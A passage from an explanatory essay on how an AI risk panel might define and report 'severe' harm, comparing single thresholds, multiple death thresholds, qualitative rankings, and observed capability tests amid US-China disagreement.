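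The version without an evaluative word contains the highest probability of the four, so a plain description isn't always less alarming. The panel also had to choose which event to describe. It could have described an attack that closes one hospital for a day, which would be more likely, or one that closes every hospital in a country.

The version with several thresholds is probably the most useful to a ministry. Only it shows how quickly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises, and a reader who rejects one threshold can use another. The panel's single number would work better for a speech or a headline.

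### Harms that nobody can count

Deaths are easy to count, but Raman and colleagues also include the decline of democratic norms among the harms that matter, and that has no unit of measurement. They recommend adding qualitative assessments to numerical ones.

Some of these harms have parts that people can count. A panel can't measure discrimination as a whole, but it can report that a hiring system rejected qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men, and how many women applied. A plain description like this, without evaluative words, works quite well here.

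For other harms, the panel could use a ranked list of events instead of numbers: AI-generated lies delay an election result, a court annuls an election because of them, or a government stops holding elections. It could then estimate the probability of each. Most people would agree on the order of these three, but adding mass surveillance to the list would make the ranking more controversial. A wider process would help most with rankings like that, because they depend mainly on what people value, and AI experts have no special knowledge of that.

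A panel that defined "severe" only by deaths would do worst. Its definition would be precise, but it would exclude any loss of democracy that killed no one.

### Governments that disagree

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, are not close to agreeing on a shared definition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as drifting further apart. China took part in the discussions at Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global limits, but only with the support of the US and China.

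Under such conditions, a wider process could easily end in a definition loose enough for everyone to sign, which would be little better than having none. The panel can set a number without everyone's agreement, but a government that dislikes the number could use it as a reason to dismiss the finding. Reporting at several thresholds largely avoids both problems, because governments can accept the same figures and still disagree about which one matters.

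Governments sometimes disagree about whether an effect is a harm, and no threshold can settle that. If an AI system helps millions of people criticise their rulers, one government may see a threat to public order and another a gain for democracy. The panel can still describe what the system did and how many people used it, and both governments can accept that description.

Governments that want to act together need a shared threshold. If two countries promise each other to stop training any model that poses a severe risk but define "severe" differently, each may accuse the other of cheating. Only the two governments can negotiate the definition, but they could use a panel's figures at several thresholds to see what each possible definition would cover.

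### Too little evidence for numbers

For the largest risks, a panel may have no good probabilities to report. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may suggest a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose panel members' estimates of the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people range from 0.01% to 10% (again, invented numbers). A single average would hide this thousandfold disagreement, and in a table it would look as reliable as the figures above it. The panel should print the whole range or write "no reliable estimate" in that row.

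A definition of "severe" doesn't have this problem, because it needs no probability. A panel can define "severe" as at least 100 deaths and still say that it doesn't know how likely a severe attack is. A definition is most useful when the evidence is thin, because readers may then have only the word to rely on, whereas a panel with good data can give the figures instead.

The panel can also report what testers have observed, as the ministers in Seoul did when they named dangerous abilities instead of numbers of deaths. To take an invented example, it might report that beginners completed six of the eight steps of an attack on a hospital network with a model's help, and two without it. The panel could add that it doesn't know how many people would try, but that a successful attack could kill at least 100 patients. A health minister could use this to decide whether to spend more on hospital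 security, without needing a probability or the word "severe".
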